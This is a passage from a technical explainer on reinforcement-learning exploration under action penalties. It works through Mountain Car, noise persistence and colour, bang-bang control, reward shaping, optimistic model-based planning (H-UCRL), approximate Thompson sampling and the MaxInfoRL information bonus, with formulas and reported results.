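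Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drove the car with only Gaussian noise of σ = 0.6 and recorded an average return of −30.2. The formula gives −36, or about −30.2 after correcting for their clipping of forces beyond full throttle. The close match supports the calculation and implies that the car almost never reached the goal, since even one success in a hundred episodes would have raised the average by about 1.

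The penalty's effect on exploration depends on the algorithm. When the policy learns its own σ, as in the policy-gradient method PPO (proximal policy optimisation), training can reduce the noise directly. DDPG adds its noise from outside the policy, so training cannot reduce it. But the actor can still learn to output a force near zero, and then the car reaches the flag only if the noise happens to drive it there.

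*Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first effect in simulated robots. With default settings, PPO cut σ quickly early in training and collected the easy parts of the reward, such as lower energy use and staying upright. It kept cutting σ after progress on the actual task had stopped. A robot dog that was supposed to walk along a beam learned to balance on it and then stopped exploring.

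### Pushing the same way for longer

Some noise helps the car less than other noise of the same size. If the agent draws a new random force at every step, pushes to the left and right largely cancel. Vashishtha describes this for the version of Mountain Car with three discrete actions, where ε-greedy exploration leaves the car trapped at the bottom of the valley.

Ignoring gravity, ten steps of full throttle in one direction change the car's velocity by 0.015. If the agent instead picks full throttle left or right at random on each step, ten steps typically change it by about 0.005. The energy penalty is exactly 1 in both cases. Near the bottom of the valley, the car swings back and forth about once every 73 steps, so a useful push has to last for tens of steps and then reverse.

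Nuijten and de Vries tested a random policy that chose full throttle to the left or right and held each choice for ten steps. It reached the flag in 72 per cent of episodes, which lasted at most 400 steps. Their version had no energy charge, but a charge of 0.1 per step would total at most 40 per episode, so this policy would still earn at least 72 − 40 = 32 on average. An agent that explored this way would learn from its earliest data that driving earns more than resting, with no change to the reward. The reward is deceptive only when the agent's way of exploring rarely reaches the flag.

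Hollenstein and colleagues compared independent Gaussian noise with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each value equals the previous one plus a small random change and a weak pull back to zero. With their settings, a push fades over several hundred steps. Without learning, the two kinds of noise had nearly the same average return, −30.2 and −30.4. They then trained DDPG and two related algorithms, TD3 and SAC, with each kind. Training failed with Gaussian noise and succeeded with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. The average energy penalty was the same, so its size cannot explain the difference.

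Persistent noise is not enough by itself, though. Colas and colleagues also used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise on the actions when DDPG reached the flag in only 22 per cent of trials, but their noise was weaker, with a scale of 0.3 compared with 0.5. They got significantly better results when the scale started at 0.6 and fell steadily to zero, which they attribute to the stronger noise at the beginning. Hollenstein and colleagues also found that Mountain Car benefits from strong noise, but that strong noise can ruin learning on other tasks. A simulated walking robot in their tests needed very weak noise, and in most of their environments wider exploration went with lower performance.

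Recent work treats persistence as something the designer can tune. Engineers describe noise by its "colour". White noise is independent at every step and has equal power at all frequencies. In pink noise the power falls in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency, and in red noise it falls as 1/f², so slow changes dominate. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) models its noise on babies' movements and concludes that the best colour depends on the task. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) tested schedules that move between white and red noise during training, on four tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand. For algorithms that learn from stored experience, it recommends replacing white noise with red, whereas an influential 2023 paper recommended pink as the default.

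The mechanics of Mountain Car suggest why no single noise colour suits every task. If the noise changes at every step, its pushes cancel out, and if it hardly changes during an episode, it holds the car against one slope. The most useful noise changes direction at about the rate at which the car swings, and that rate is different for other machines.

### Using only the extremes

The designer can also remove the gentle actions, leaving the policy to choose only between full throttle to the left and full throttle to the right. This is called bang-bang control. Because a² is then always 1, the action cost becomes a fixed energy charge of 0.1 per step, and the agent can reduce the total only by reaching the flag sooner.

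Seyde and colleagues tested this idea in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) on three other simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and running on four. They compared bang-bang policies, Gaussian policies and "bang-off-bang" policies, which can also choose zero. All three performed similarly when the reward gave frequent feedback. They then made the reward sparse and added a quadratic penalty on force. The bang-bang policies solved the tasks, but the Gaussian and bang-off-bang policies ended with returns of zero because they had learned to save energy instead of searching for the reward.

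Bang-off-bang policies can use the same extreme forces as bang-bang policies and differ only in that they can also apply no force, which avoids the charge. On the sparse cart-pole and walking tasks without the charge, they eventually did as well as the others, so the combination of a charge and a way to avoid it stops them from learning.

However, the final policy still cannot use moderate force. A bang-bang controller that has swung up a pole must keep pushing the cart left and right at full force to hold the pole up, and it incurs the full energy charge at every step. On a real robot, this causes the wear that the penalty was meant to prevent. In Mountain Car the loss is small, since reaching the goal at full throttle in 100 steps scores 90 and the trained TD3 agent averages 93.5. The loss would be much larger in a task where the agent has to stay still after reaching its goal. Seyde and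 colleagues leave open how to escape local optima while still learning smooth control.

### A floor under the noise

Yan and colleagues keep the Gaussian policy and forbid it to become too certain too early. Their method sets a minimum for the standard deviation:

σ_min = σ₀ · (1 − g)

Here g is goal achievement, the share of the maximum goal reward that the agent currently earns. When the parts of the reward are known separately, g leaves out action penalties and other auxiliary terms, so the agent cannot lower the noise floor by saving energy. At the start, g is zero and the noise cannot fall below σ₀. The researchers recommend setting σ₀ between 0.5 and 0.75. As the agent improves, the floor drops and the policy can become precise.

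They tested the floor on five demanding simulated robot tasks, including a humanoid that dribbles a ball and another that walks a tightrope, and varied the penalty weight on squared actions from 0.005 to 0.08. Returns here exclude the penalty. PPO without the floor was very sensitive to the weight, even after tuning. In the dribbling task, its average return at a weight of 0.01 was roughly nine times its return at 0.04. With the floor, performance held up in every task from 0.005 to 0.04. At 0.08, both versions performed poorly on dribbling and on the dog's balance beam, so the floor widens the range of workable penalties but doesn't remove the upper limit.

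The usual alternative is an entropy bonus, and these experiments show two of its weaknesses. On some tasks, the tuned PPO agents earned the bonus by making large random movements in joints that hardly mattered for what they had already learned. On a version of the tightrope task with discrete actions, three of five runs with one of the two best bonus weights learned to stand still and save energy. With the other weight, every run learned to move, but the robots moved clumsily and used a lot of energy. Their returns were lower, so choosing between the weights by total return would have favored the one that produced the motionless robots.

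The floor depends on knowing roughly what good performance is. Yan and colleagues tried replacing the known maximum with an estimate of the total return. A much too low estimate made the method fail on four tasks, and one ten times the return of the best tuned PPO kept the agent too random to settle. They designed the method for tasks with frequent rewards and warn that it may do little when rewards are sparse. In Mountain Car, for example, the floor would stay at σ₀ until the first success, but independent noise with σ = 0.6 almost never gets the car to the flag. The agent would keep incurring the energy charge for noise that does not help, unless the noise also persisted from one step to the next.

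### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

The last repair changes the reward. Potential-based shaping, which the first section introduced, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where Φ is the potential that the designer assigns to a state. It leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel over an episode. Their discounted sum from step 0 to step T is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

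Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The starting potential is the same for all policies. The final term vanishes if the task continues forever with discounting, or if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. All policies then gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Shaping does not remove the energy charge or the advantage of resting over failing. It only gives the agent some of the reward earlier, when it makes progress. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) prove that in soft Q-learning, a value-based method, shaping has exactly the same effect on learning as starting every estimate higher by Φ(s), provided the estimates are stored in a table. The equivalence can fail with neural networks.

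Xiao and colleagues tried shaping on Mountain Car with A2C, running each version ten times. Every run ended with the car either reaching the flag or sitting at the bottom of the valley.

| Added to the reward | Runs that learned to reach the flag |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Potential based on position | 20% |
| Look-ahead advice | 40% |
| Look-back advice | 100% |

The position-based potential was x + 2, which increases towards the flag. With ten runs each, the difference between 10 and 20 per cent is a single run, so there is no good evidence that this potential helped. The researchers point out that the car has to back away from the flag to gain momentum, which this potential discourages.

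Advice uses a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. Xiao and colleagues set Φ(s, a) to 1 when the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, and to 0 otherwise. The look-ahead form adds γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the reward, where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The look-back form adds Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋₁, a₋₁)/γ, where s₋₁ and a₋₁ are the previous state and action. With look-ahead advice, the best policy for the altered reward may not be the best for the original one, so the algorithm has to add Φ(s, a) back when it updates the policy. The look-back form needs no such correction. It also doesn't rely on an estimate of the next action, which Xiao and colleagues suggest as a reason for its better results.

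Look-back advice succeeded in all ten runs, but its advice to push in the direction of motion is nearly the solution to the task, and the designer had to know it beforehand. This rule is elementary physics for a car in a valley, but no comparably simple rule exists for a humanoid that has to dribble a ball.

The success rates are also hard to compare with those of Colas and colleagues, because Xiao and colleagues used a penalty of a² per step, ten times the standard one. At that rate, 100 steps of full throttle cancel the reward of 100 for reaching the flag. The route of the trained TD3 agent would still return about 35 before discounting, so driving remains better than staying at the bottom, but by a much smaller margin. The discount factor of 0.99 narrows the margin further, since a reward of 100 received after 100 steps counts for only about 37 at the start. Some of the failures without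 advice may therefore occur because the penalty is close to the level at which staying at the bottom is the best policy.

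## Pendulum and half-cheetah: optimistic planning under rising action costs

Curi and colleagues ran the same algorithms on the same simulated robots with several weights on the action penalty. In their simplest task, a motor has to swing a hanging pendulum up and balance it. Every method learned to do this without a penalty, but only a method that plans optimistically did so at a penalty weight of 0.2.

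### Planning in a learned model

The agents in this study are model-based, which means that they learn to predict how the environment responds and then plan with those predictions. The environment follows

s′ = f(s, a) + ω

where f is the dynamics, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, and ω is random noise. The agent doesn't know f. It does know the reward function, so it can score any sequence of states and actions that it simulates.

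Before each episode, the agent searches for the policy that does best in its learned model. It runs that policy once on the real system, adds the recorded transitions to its data and refits the model. Most of the trial and error happens in the model, so the agent needs few real episodes. In this study, a simulated robot arm had 50 episodes and a running robot had 250.

The model also has to represent how uncertain its predictions are. Curi and colleagues mainly used an ensemble of five neural networks, each trained on its own random reweighting of the data. The networks' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, so their spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. On the pendulum, the researchers also used Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction an error bar that widens with distance from the data. Both kinds of model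 supply a predicted next state μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a).

### Averaging over what the agent does not know

The usual way to plan with such a model is to choose the policy with the highest average return over all the dynamics that fit the data, weighted by their probability. Curi and colleagues call this greedy exploitation. It treats the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics like randomness in the environment, although the agent could resolve that uncertainty by trying something.

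Suppose a manoeuvre has an action cost of 2 and either always earns a reward of 10 or never does. The agent believes there is a 5 per cent chance that it works. The average return is then 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5, and doing nothing returns 0, so an agent that maximises average return doesn't try the manoeuvre. It therefore collects no data about the manoeuvre, its estimate stays at 5 per cent, and it makes the same choice in every later episode. If the manoeuvre had no action cost, its average return would be 0.5 and the same agent would try it immediately.

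An agent that uses Thompson sampling, as in Deep Sea, tries the manoeuvre in about one episode in twenty, when it draws dynamics under which the manoeuvre works. The chance that it still hasn't tried after 50 episodes is 8 per cent. An optimistic agent plans for the best outcome it can't rule out, a net return of 8, so it tries the manoeuvre in the first episode. If the manoeuvre fails, the agent has lost 2 and has no reason to try again.

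More generally, let p be the chance that the manoeuvre works, R its reward and C its cost. The averaging agent tries it only if pR > C, while the optimistic agent tries it whenever R > C, which is when the manoeuvre is worth doing if it works. In the example, any cost between 0.5 and 10 permanently deters the averaging agent from something that may be well worth doing. Early in training, p is small for any long manoeuvre, so even a small cost deters the averaging agent.

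The pendulum's swing-up is a manoeuvre of this kind. It needs a long series of well-timed pushes. To plan greedily, Curi and colleagues simulated many trajectories, drawing each next state at random from the ensemble's overall prediction and spread. The random draws disturb the timing of the pushes, so few of the simulated attempts reach the top, but all of them incur the penalty.

Greedy planning can also get stuck without an action cost, as Curi and colleagues show in an example with a single decision. The agent repeatedly picks a number θ and receives a reward that depends on θ in an unknown way. Its Gaussian process predicts zero reward for values of θ far from any it has tried, so the greedy agent keeps repeating the first θ that returns more than zero, even when much better ones exist. The researchers also tried an optimistic rule, which picks the θ with the highest μ(θ) + βσ(θ). The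 greedy rule is the same formula with β = 0. With β = 2, the agent came close to the best value after a few tries.

### Hallucinated controls

The optimistic method is called H-UCRL, short for hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning. It starts from a confidence interval around each prediction and assumes that the true next state lies inside it:

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a)

A model is calibrated if this holds for each component of the state (the pendulum's angle and its speed, for example) and for all states and actions at once. The number β sets the width of the interval and therefore how optimistic the agent can be.

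An older method, UCRL, searches over all policies and all dynamics inside these intervals for the combination with the highest return. For continuous states and actions, this search is generally intractable. Curi and colleagues make it manageable by writing the candidate dynamics as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) · η(s)

where η(s) contains one number between −1 and 1 for each component of the state. With η = 0 the next state is the predicted one, and with η = 1 or −1 it lies at the upper or lower edge of the interval. Choosing the dynamics now means choosing η in every state, which has the same form as choosing an action.

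H-UCRL therefore lets the planner choose η as a second set of controls. The motor controls set the torque, and the "hallucinated" controls pick the most favourable next state within the interval. The hallucinated controls carry no penalty. Any planner that works for greedy exploitation can solve the enlarged problem, and the agent sends only the motor controls to the real robot.

Suppose the model predicts that the next push will give the pendulum a speed of 1.0, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The planner picks 1.2 and continues from there. If the interval stays this wide, ten steps can add 2 units of speed that the motor never supplied. The plan will probably fail on the real pendulum, but the agent will have collected data along a route that could lead to the top. Once the intervals have shrunk to a tenth of their width, ten steps add only 0.2, and the plan has to rely on the speed the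 motor can supply.

In the recorded trajectories, the simulated pendulum reached the top in the first episode, and the real one followed the same path after a few more episodes. At higher penalty weights, the agent used smaller torques and took longer to find a real swing-up. This is probably because the hallucinated controls carry no penalty, so the agent plans with them for as long as the intervals allow.

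The enlarged problem has one extra control for each component of the state, so the pendulum goes from one control to three. Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, has 17 state components and goes from six controls to 23. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (*SOMBRL*, 2025) consider this growth prohibitive for high-dimensional tasks and add the model's uncertainty to the reward instead.

Even on these smaller robots, planning takes considerable computation. H-UCRL uses simulated data to train one neural network to choose the motor controls and another to choose the hallucinated ones. At each real step, it simulates many candidate sequences and shifts the networks' output towards the best ones. A learned value function estimates the return beyond the end of these short simulations.

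### What the regret bound guarantees

Curi and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return that the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start:

R_T = Σₜ [ J(f, π*) − J(f, πₜ) ]

The sum runs over T episodes. J(f, π) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics f, π* is the best policy, and πₜ is the one the agent uses in episode t. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

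The proof shows why optimism prevents the agent from getting stuck. If the model is calibrated, the true dynamics are among the candidates, so the optimistic plan's predicted return is at least as high as the best achievable return. The loss in an episode is then at most the difference between the predicted and actual returns. This difference can be large only if the real trajectory departs from the planned one, which requires the agent to pass through states where its model is uncertain. Every episode with a large loss therefore yields useful data. A greedy agent, by contrast, can fall far short of the best policy while visiting only states it already knows well.

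The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ O( L_σ^N · β^N · √(T · N³ · I_T) )

Here N is the number of steps in an episode, and L_σ limits how quickly the uncertainty σ can change between neighbouring states. I_T is the largest total squared uncertainty the agent could meet in T episodes, so it is small for a model that learns quickly. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, that the noise has no heavy tails, and that the dynamics, reward, policies and model predictions all change smoothly.

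The bound is useful only if I_T grows slowly enough. Curi and colleagues prove that it does for Gaussian processes with common settings, but say that no such proof is possible for models in general. They therefore have no guarantee for the neural networks used in most of their experiments.

The bound also grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If L_σ · β is 2, a 400-step episode of the pendulum task contributes a factor of about 10¹²⁰, because the proof allows the gap between the planned and real trajectories to multiply at every step. In practice, H-UCRL learned much faster than the bound suggests. On a cart-pole task with 200 steps per episode, it found a swing-up after five episodes.

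Optimistic algorithms can avoid exponential growth. In *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) list a bound that Kakade and colleagues gave for another optimistic algorithm, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. They prove a similar bound for posterior sampling. However, Kakade and colleagues assume that something can solve the optimistic planning problem, and Flynn and colleagues assume that the agent can compute the best policy for each model it draws. Curi and colleagues describe their exponential factor as a tradeoff for having an algorithm that people can run.

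### Raising the penalty weight

In the pendulum task, the agent receives a reward of up to 1 per step while the pendulum is nearly still and within about 18 degrees of upright, and nothing while it hangs. Torques of up to a tenth of the maximum carry no penalty. Above that, the penalty rises steeply to almost the full penalty weight. At a weight of 0.2, an agent that pushed hard for all 400 steps would lose at most 80, so its total reward would be positive if it kept the pendulum upright for 100 steps. Swinging up is therefore much better than letting the pendulum hang.

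With an action-cost weight of zero, greedy planning, Thompson sampling and H-UCRL did equally well, because random variation was enough to find the swing-up. At 0.1, greedy planning found it only in some runs. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. The advantage of optimism appeared with Gaussian processes and two kinds of neural-network ensemble, so it doesn't depend on one type of model.

The cart-pole task gave a similar result. At a weight of 0.2, Thompson sampling found a swing-up in only one run, and only after 35 episodes.

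For a larger robot, Curi and colleagues used a simulated arm with seven joints that has to bring its hand to a target. In the sparse version of this task, called Sparse Reacher, the reward is close to 1 at the target and fades almost to nothing further away. H-UCRL did better than the other two methods, especially at larger penalty weights. The action cost in this task is

ρ · (1 − exp(−Σ aᵢ²))

where aᵢ is the torque at joint i, which can range from −20 to 20. A torque of only 1 at each joint already incurs 99.9 per cent of the maximum charge. The arm therefore pays almost a flat fee for moving at all, and it can save only by staying almost completely limp.

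Half-cheetah earns reward for running forward, up to a speed of 10 metres per second. Over 250 episodes of 1,000 steps, H-UCRL learned faster than the other methods at every penalty weight, including zero. At the larger weights, greedy planning and Thompson sampling settled into poor local optima, and the gap was considerable at a weight of 1. Curi and colleagues attribute the difference at zero, where there is no action penalty, to the complicated way the joints have to work together, which also makes exploration useful.

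### Tasks where the method made no difference

On two other arm tasks, all three methods did equally well at every penalty weight tested. In Reacher, the arm again has to move its hand to a target, but it loses reward at every step in proportion to the squared distance. In Pusher, it has to push an object to a target, with similar penalties for the distance from hand to object and from object to target. Both tasks also penalize squared torques.

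An agent that stays still in these tasks keeps losing reward for as long as the hand or object is in the wrong place. The quadratic form of the penalty also matters. Suppose a small push of size a in the right direction improves the task reward by g · a and incurs a penalty of ρ · a². The push then increases the total reward whenever a is smaller than g/ρ. Raising ρ makes the best push smaller but never zero, so the agent always has a reason to start moving. On the hanging pendulum, by contrast, a slightly harder push brings no task reward.

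Curi and colleagues suggest that the structure of the reward and the arm's surplus of motors explain the equal results. They also cite a proof that greedy planning is good enough when dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic. The arm's dynamics aren't linear, so the proof doesn't strictly apply, but the reward is also quadratic.

The penalty is therefore most dangerous when small improvements in behaviour earn no reward. Frequent rewards reduce the danger but don't remove it. The greedy agent still got stuck in half-cheetah, where every increase in forward speed earns reward.

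### Why approximate Thompson sampling failed

Curi and colleagues expected Thompson sampling to work despite high penalties, but it didn't. They approximated it with a method from *Ensemble Sampling* (2017), which draws one member of an ensemble at random and treats it as a draw from the posterior. They used the pendulum to test several explanations for the failure.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
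|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a swing-up in the drawn model, but it fails in reality | Compare returns in simulation and reality | Returns were low in simulation too |
| The networks hardly disagree | Measure the uncertainty along simulated trajectories | At least as large as with H-UCRL |
| Five networks are too few | Use up to 100 | At weight 0.1, one run in five succeeded with 20 or more; at 0.2, none did |
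| Reweighting the data makes the networks inconsistent | Train without reweighting | Almost no change |
| Ensembles are a poor approximation | Use two approximations to a Gaussian process | No swing-up at any weight above zero |

They also took the ensembles that H-UCRL had trained after one, five and ten episodes and searched for a good policy in each of the five networks separately. After one episode, even the best of these policies returned zero, whereas planning with hallucinated controls always found a swing-up in simulation. After ten episodes, one of the single networks allowed a swing-up at a penalty weight of 0.1, but none did at 0.2.

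Their explanation is that one network may be too optimistic about some states and another about others. A Thompson sampler has to use the same network for the whole episode, so it needs one whose predictions are favourable all the way to the top. H-UCRL can pick a favourable outcome at every step. Covering every combination of five predictions over ten steps would take 5¹⁰ networks, almost ten million.

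The failure at 0.2 could also have a simpler cause in the planner, which itself searches by trial and error and incurs the simulated action cost on every failed attempt. It may therefore settle on doing nothing even in a model where a swing-up is possible. Hallucinated controls have no action cost and can carry the simulated pendulum to the top, so they may help the planner search as well as make the agent optimistic. Running the planner with the true dynamics and no hallucinated controls would distinguish the two effects. If it still failed, the planner would partly explain the results of greedy planning and Thompson sampling.

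Other work also suggests that the approximation is a weakness. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) tested ensembles and other approximations on simpler problems with a single decision per round. These approximations explored too little for the posterior to narrow, and adding forced exploration helped.

Thompson sampling has much better guarantees when the posterior is exact. Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025) prove in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero when Gaussian processes describe both the reward and the dynamics. Flynn and colleagues state that posterior sampling usually performs better than optimism. The ensembles that explored successfully in Deep Sea estimated values, not dynamics. The pendulum results are therefore evidence against a particular way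 of sampling dynamics, and much weaker evidence against Thompson sampling in general.

### Calibration, chance and a known reward

H-UCRL depends on well-calibrated confidence intervals. Intervals that are too narrow may exclude the swing-up, so the agent behaves much like a greedy one, and intervals that are too wide make the agent waste episodes on impossible plans. NeurIPS reviewers objected that Curi and colleagues had neither shown that their ensembles were calibrated nor tested different values of β.

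Later evidence suggests that calibration is a problem. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, tested MBPO, a widely used method that also relies on an ensemble and normally limits how large the predicted variances can become. Without the limit, MBPO completely failed to learn half-cheetah, which they take as a sign of poor calibration. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists reliable uncertainty estimates among the practical challenges for deep networks. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, avoid these estimates by adding a term to the model's training that shifts simulated outcomes towards higher rewards.

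Each setting was run only five times. A method that succeeds in 45 per cent of runs would still fail in all five about one time in twenty. If one method succeeded in all five runs and another failed in all five, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance, but smaller differences between average returns deserve little weight. In its overall assessment, the conference praised the potential impact of the work by Curi and colleagues but found the experiments "not entirely convincing".

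Nearly all the test environments, like the standard Deep Sea grid, were also deterministic, which favours the optimistic agent. In a noisy environment, it may have to repeat a penalised attempt several times before it can tell whether a poor result came from the plan or from chance.

One reviewer suspected that the researchers had adjusted the penalty to make their method look better, because on most tasks H-UCRL had an advantage only when the penalty was high. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that H-UCRL is better in general. It matters less to the claim that action costs hinder learning, because the comparison across penalty weights shows that greedy planning solves the pendulum task when the penalty is low but fails when it rises.

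The agent's knowledge of the reward function is a more serious limitation. H-UCRL knows from the start that an upright pendulum earns reward and only has to find out how to get there. Curi and colleagues say that standard techniques extend their results to unknown rewards, but they did not test this. (Optimism can fail outright if the agent has to pay to see its reward, as a later section describes.)

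Bayrooti and colleagues tested an agent that learns the reward as well. Their method, HOT-GP, uses a Gaussian process that predicts the reward and the next state together. In simulation, it draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted range and then uses the next state predicted to accompany that reward. They designed it this way to prevent plans that depend on states the robot can't reach, a weakness they suspect H-UCRL has.

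On a task where a robot has to visit as many valuable places as possible, HOT-GP did better than a version of H-UCRL, even when that version was given the true reward. The comparison is not quite fair to the original H-UCRL, because this version tried five random values of η at each step and kept the best, whereas the original optimises η. This version also used β = 0.01, so its intervals extended only a hundredth of a standard deviation to either side and it was hardly optimistic. The researchers had tuned β on this task and reused the value on half-cheetah, where their version also did poorly.

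Bayrooti and colleagues also tested penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on their own version of Sparse Reacher. HOT-GP learned faster than MBPO at every weight. It also learned faster than a version of MBPO that was optimistic about the reward but did not link it to the next state. At a weight of 0.1, the least optimistic setting of HOT-GP did slightly worse than the others, which suggests that overcoming even a small penalty takes a certain amount of optimism.

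When the action cost was set to 0.3 and 0.5, it made up as much as half of the total reward, and HOT-GP directed much of its exploration at the cost instead of the target. An agent that has to learn its reward can be optimistic about finding actions with lower costs as well as about reaching the goal. H-UCRL is given the exact cost of every action, so it is optimistic only about where the actions lead.

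## Pendulum, cart-pole and walker: paying the agent for information

An exploration bonus can offset an action cost directly. The learner adds a bonus to its own reward for each transition that its model cannot yet predict, so a penalized action can look worthwhile while its effects are still unknown. The bonus shrinks as the model improves, until only the designer's reward remains. This is simpler than the hallucinated controls of H-UCRL, because the planner has no extra controls to choose. But the bonus must outweigh the action cost and last until the agent first reaches its goal.

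### What a bit of information has to be worth

Consider again the manoeuvre that has an action cost of 2 and a 5 per cent chance of being one that always earns 10. Its average return is −1.5, so an agent that maximises average return leaves it alone. A single attempt would settle whether it works. The information gain of the attempt is the reduction in uncertainty that the agent expects from it. In bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, this is

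0.05 · log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 · log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.29

If the learner gets a bonus of α for each bit of information, the attempt looks better than doing nothing once 0.29 · α exceeds 1.5, so α has to be above about 5.2. If the manoeuvre has only a 1 per cent chance of working, its average return is −1.9 and an attempt yields 0.08 bits, so α has to be about 24. Early in training, long manoeuvres look the least likely to work, so they need the largest bonus per bit.

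An optimistic agent tries the manoeuvre in both cases, because the possible reward of 10 exceeds the penalty of 2. It would ignore a manoeuvre with a penalty of 2 and a possible reward of at most 1. An agent that receives a bonus of 10 per bit of information would try that one too, because the bonus rewards information even when it can't be useful.

In a real task, one attempt is rarely enough to learn whether acting is worthwhile. The agent incurs the full action cost on every attempt, while the bonus shrinks with each one. If the bonus runs out before the first success, the agent goes back to doing nothing.

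### Measuring information with several networks

MaxInfoRL, the method that Sukhija and colleagues published in 2024, adds an information bonus to existing algorithms. The agent trains several neural networks to predict the next state and the reward. Where their predictions differ, more data would help. The information that a transition gives about the unknown dynamics and reward is at most

I(s, a) = Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ(s, a)² / σ_noise²)

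The sum runs over the components of the state plus one term for the reward. σⱼ is the spread of the networks' predictions for component j, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's own randomness. The bound is exact when the agent's uncertainty is Gaussian. MaxInfoRL uses I(s, a) as the bonus, with σ_noise fixed at 0.001. For one component, the formula gives these payments before the algorithm rescales them:

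| Spread of the predictions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The logarithm makes the bonus fade slowly at first. Reducing the spread from 0.1 to 0.01 only halves the bonus, which helps the agent keep trying after repeated penalised failures. Once the networks' predictions differ by no more than the assumed noise, the bonus almost disappears.

The fixed noise value could make the bonus too large in a noisy environment. If the true noise is 0.1, the bonus for a spread of 0.01 should be only 0.01, but setting σ_noise to 0.001 makes it more than 400 times as large. Sukhija and colleagues found that the fixed value worked robustly, but their simulated robots have little randomness.

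MaxInfoRL uses the networks only to compute the bonus and trains the policy on real transitions. Its critic, the network that estimates Q, includes future bonuses as well as future rewards in the estimate. An action can therefore receive a high value because it leads to unfamiliar states several steps later, as deep exploration requires.

### Two temperatures

The base algorithm in most of the tests is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic and a random policy and pays an entropy bonus for randomness. MaxInfoRL chooses the policy π that maximises, in each state,

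E[ Q(s, a) − α₁ · log π(a | s) + α₂ · I(s, a) ]

The temperature α₁ sets the reward for randomness, and α₂ sets the reward for information. When α₂ = 0, the formula is the same as in plain SAC.

SAC tunes α₁ automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy falls below a target and lowering it when the entropy rises above it. The target is usually minus the number of motors. For one motor with forces between −1 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 meets that target. SAC's entropy bonus therefore maintains only small random variations around the force that currently looks best, and under an action cost that force is often zero.

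MaxInfoRL adjusts α₂ by comparing the current policy with a slow-moving copy of it. It raises α₂ if the current policy would gather less information than the copy, and lowers it if the current policy would gather more. A fixed target would not work, because the information still available depends on what the model already knows. In the benchmark tasks without camera images, each update typically moves the copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current policy, so the copy lags by roughly 200 updates.

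An action cost pushes the policy towards smaller forces. The slow copy of the policy still uses larger forces and would gather more information, so α₂ rises and counteracts the cost. The designer doesn't have to work out how large the bonus should be relative to the penalty. However, the rule mainly resists sudden drops in exploration, because when exploration declines slowly, the copy also explores less and α₂ hardly changes.

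The theory behind MaxInfoRL is limited. For a given bonus, its updates provably converge to the best policy for the reward plus the bonuses, rather than the reward alone. The regret guarantee covers only problems with a single decision per round, and only a simpler version that picks the most uncertain option with a probability that shrinks over time. If that probability in round t is t^(−1/3), the total reward lost over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3) for smooth reward functions, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

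### Six methods under an action cost

Sukhija and colleagues tested MaxInfoRL on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-legged walker with an added penalty of

K · ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the length of the action vector, the square root of the sum of the squared forces. They varied K and ran each setting with five random seeds.

This penalty discourages small movements more than the squared penalties of Reacher and Pusher, under which a useful push is always worthwhile if it is small enough. Here a push of size a is penalized by K · a, so a small push that improves the task reward by g · a is worthwhile only if g exceeds K. Because the penalty depends on the length of the action vector, the first motor used also adds the most to it. Running one of the walker's six motors at full force incurs a penalty of K, while running all six incurs only about 2.4 · K.

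The comparison included plain SAC and four other ways of using a bonus, all built on SAC:

| Method | Use of the bonus | Result with action costs |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | No information bonus | Struggled, especially on cart-pole and walker |
| SACIntrinsic | Adds a normalised bonus to the reward | Poor |
| SACEIPO | Adds a bonus and tunes its weight against the reward | Poor |
| Disagreement | Follows only the bonus for the first quarter of training, then only the reward | Better |
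| Curiosity | Same schedule, with prediction error as the bonus | Better |
| MaxInfoRL | Tunes the information bonus against a slow copy of the policy | Best |

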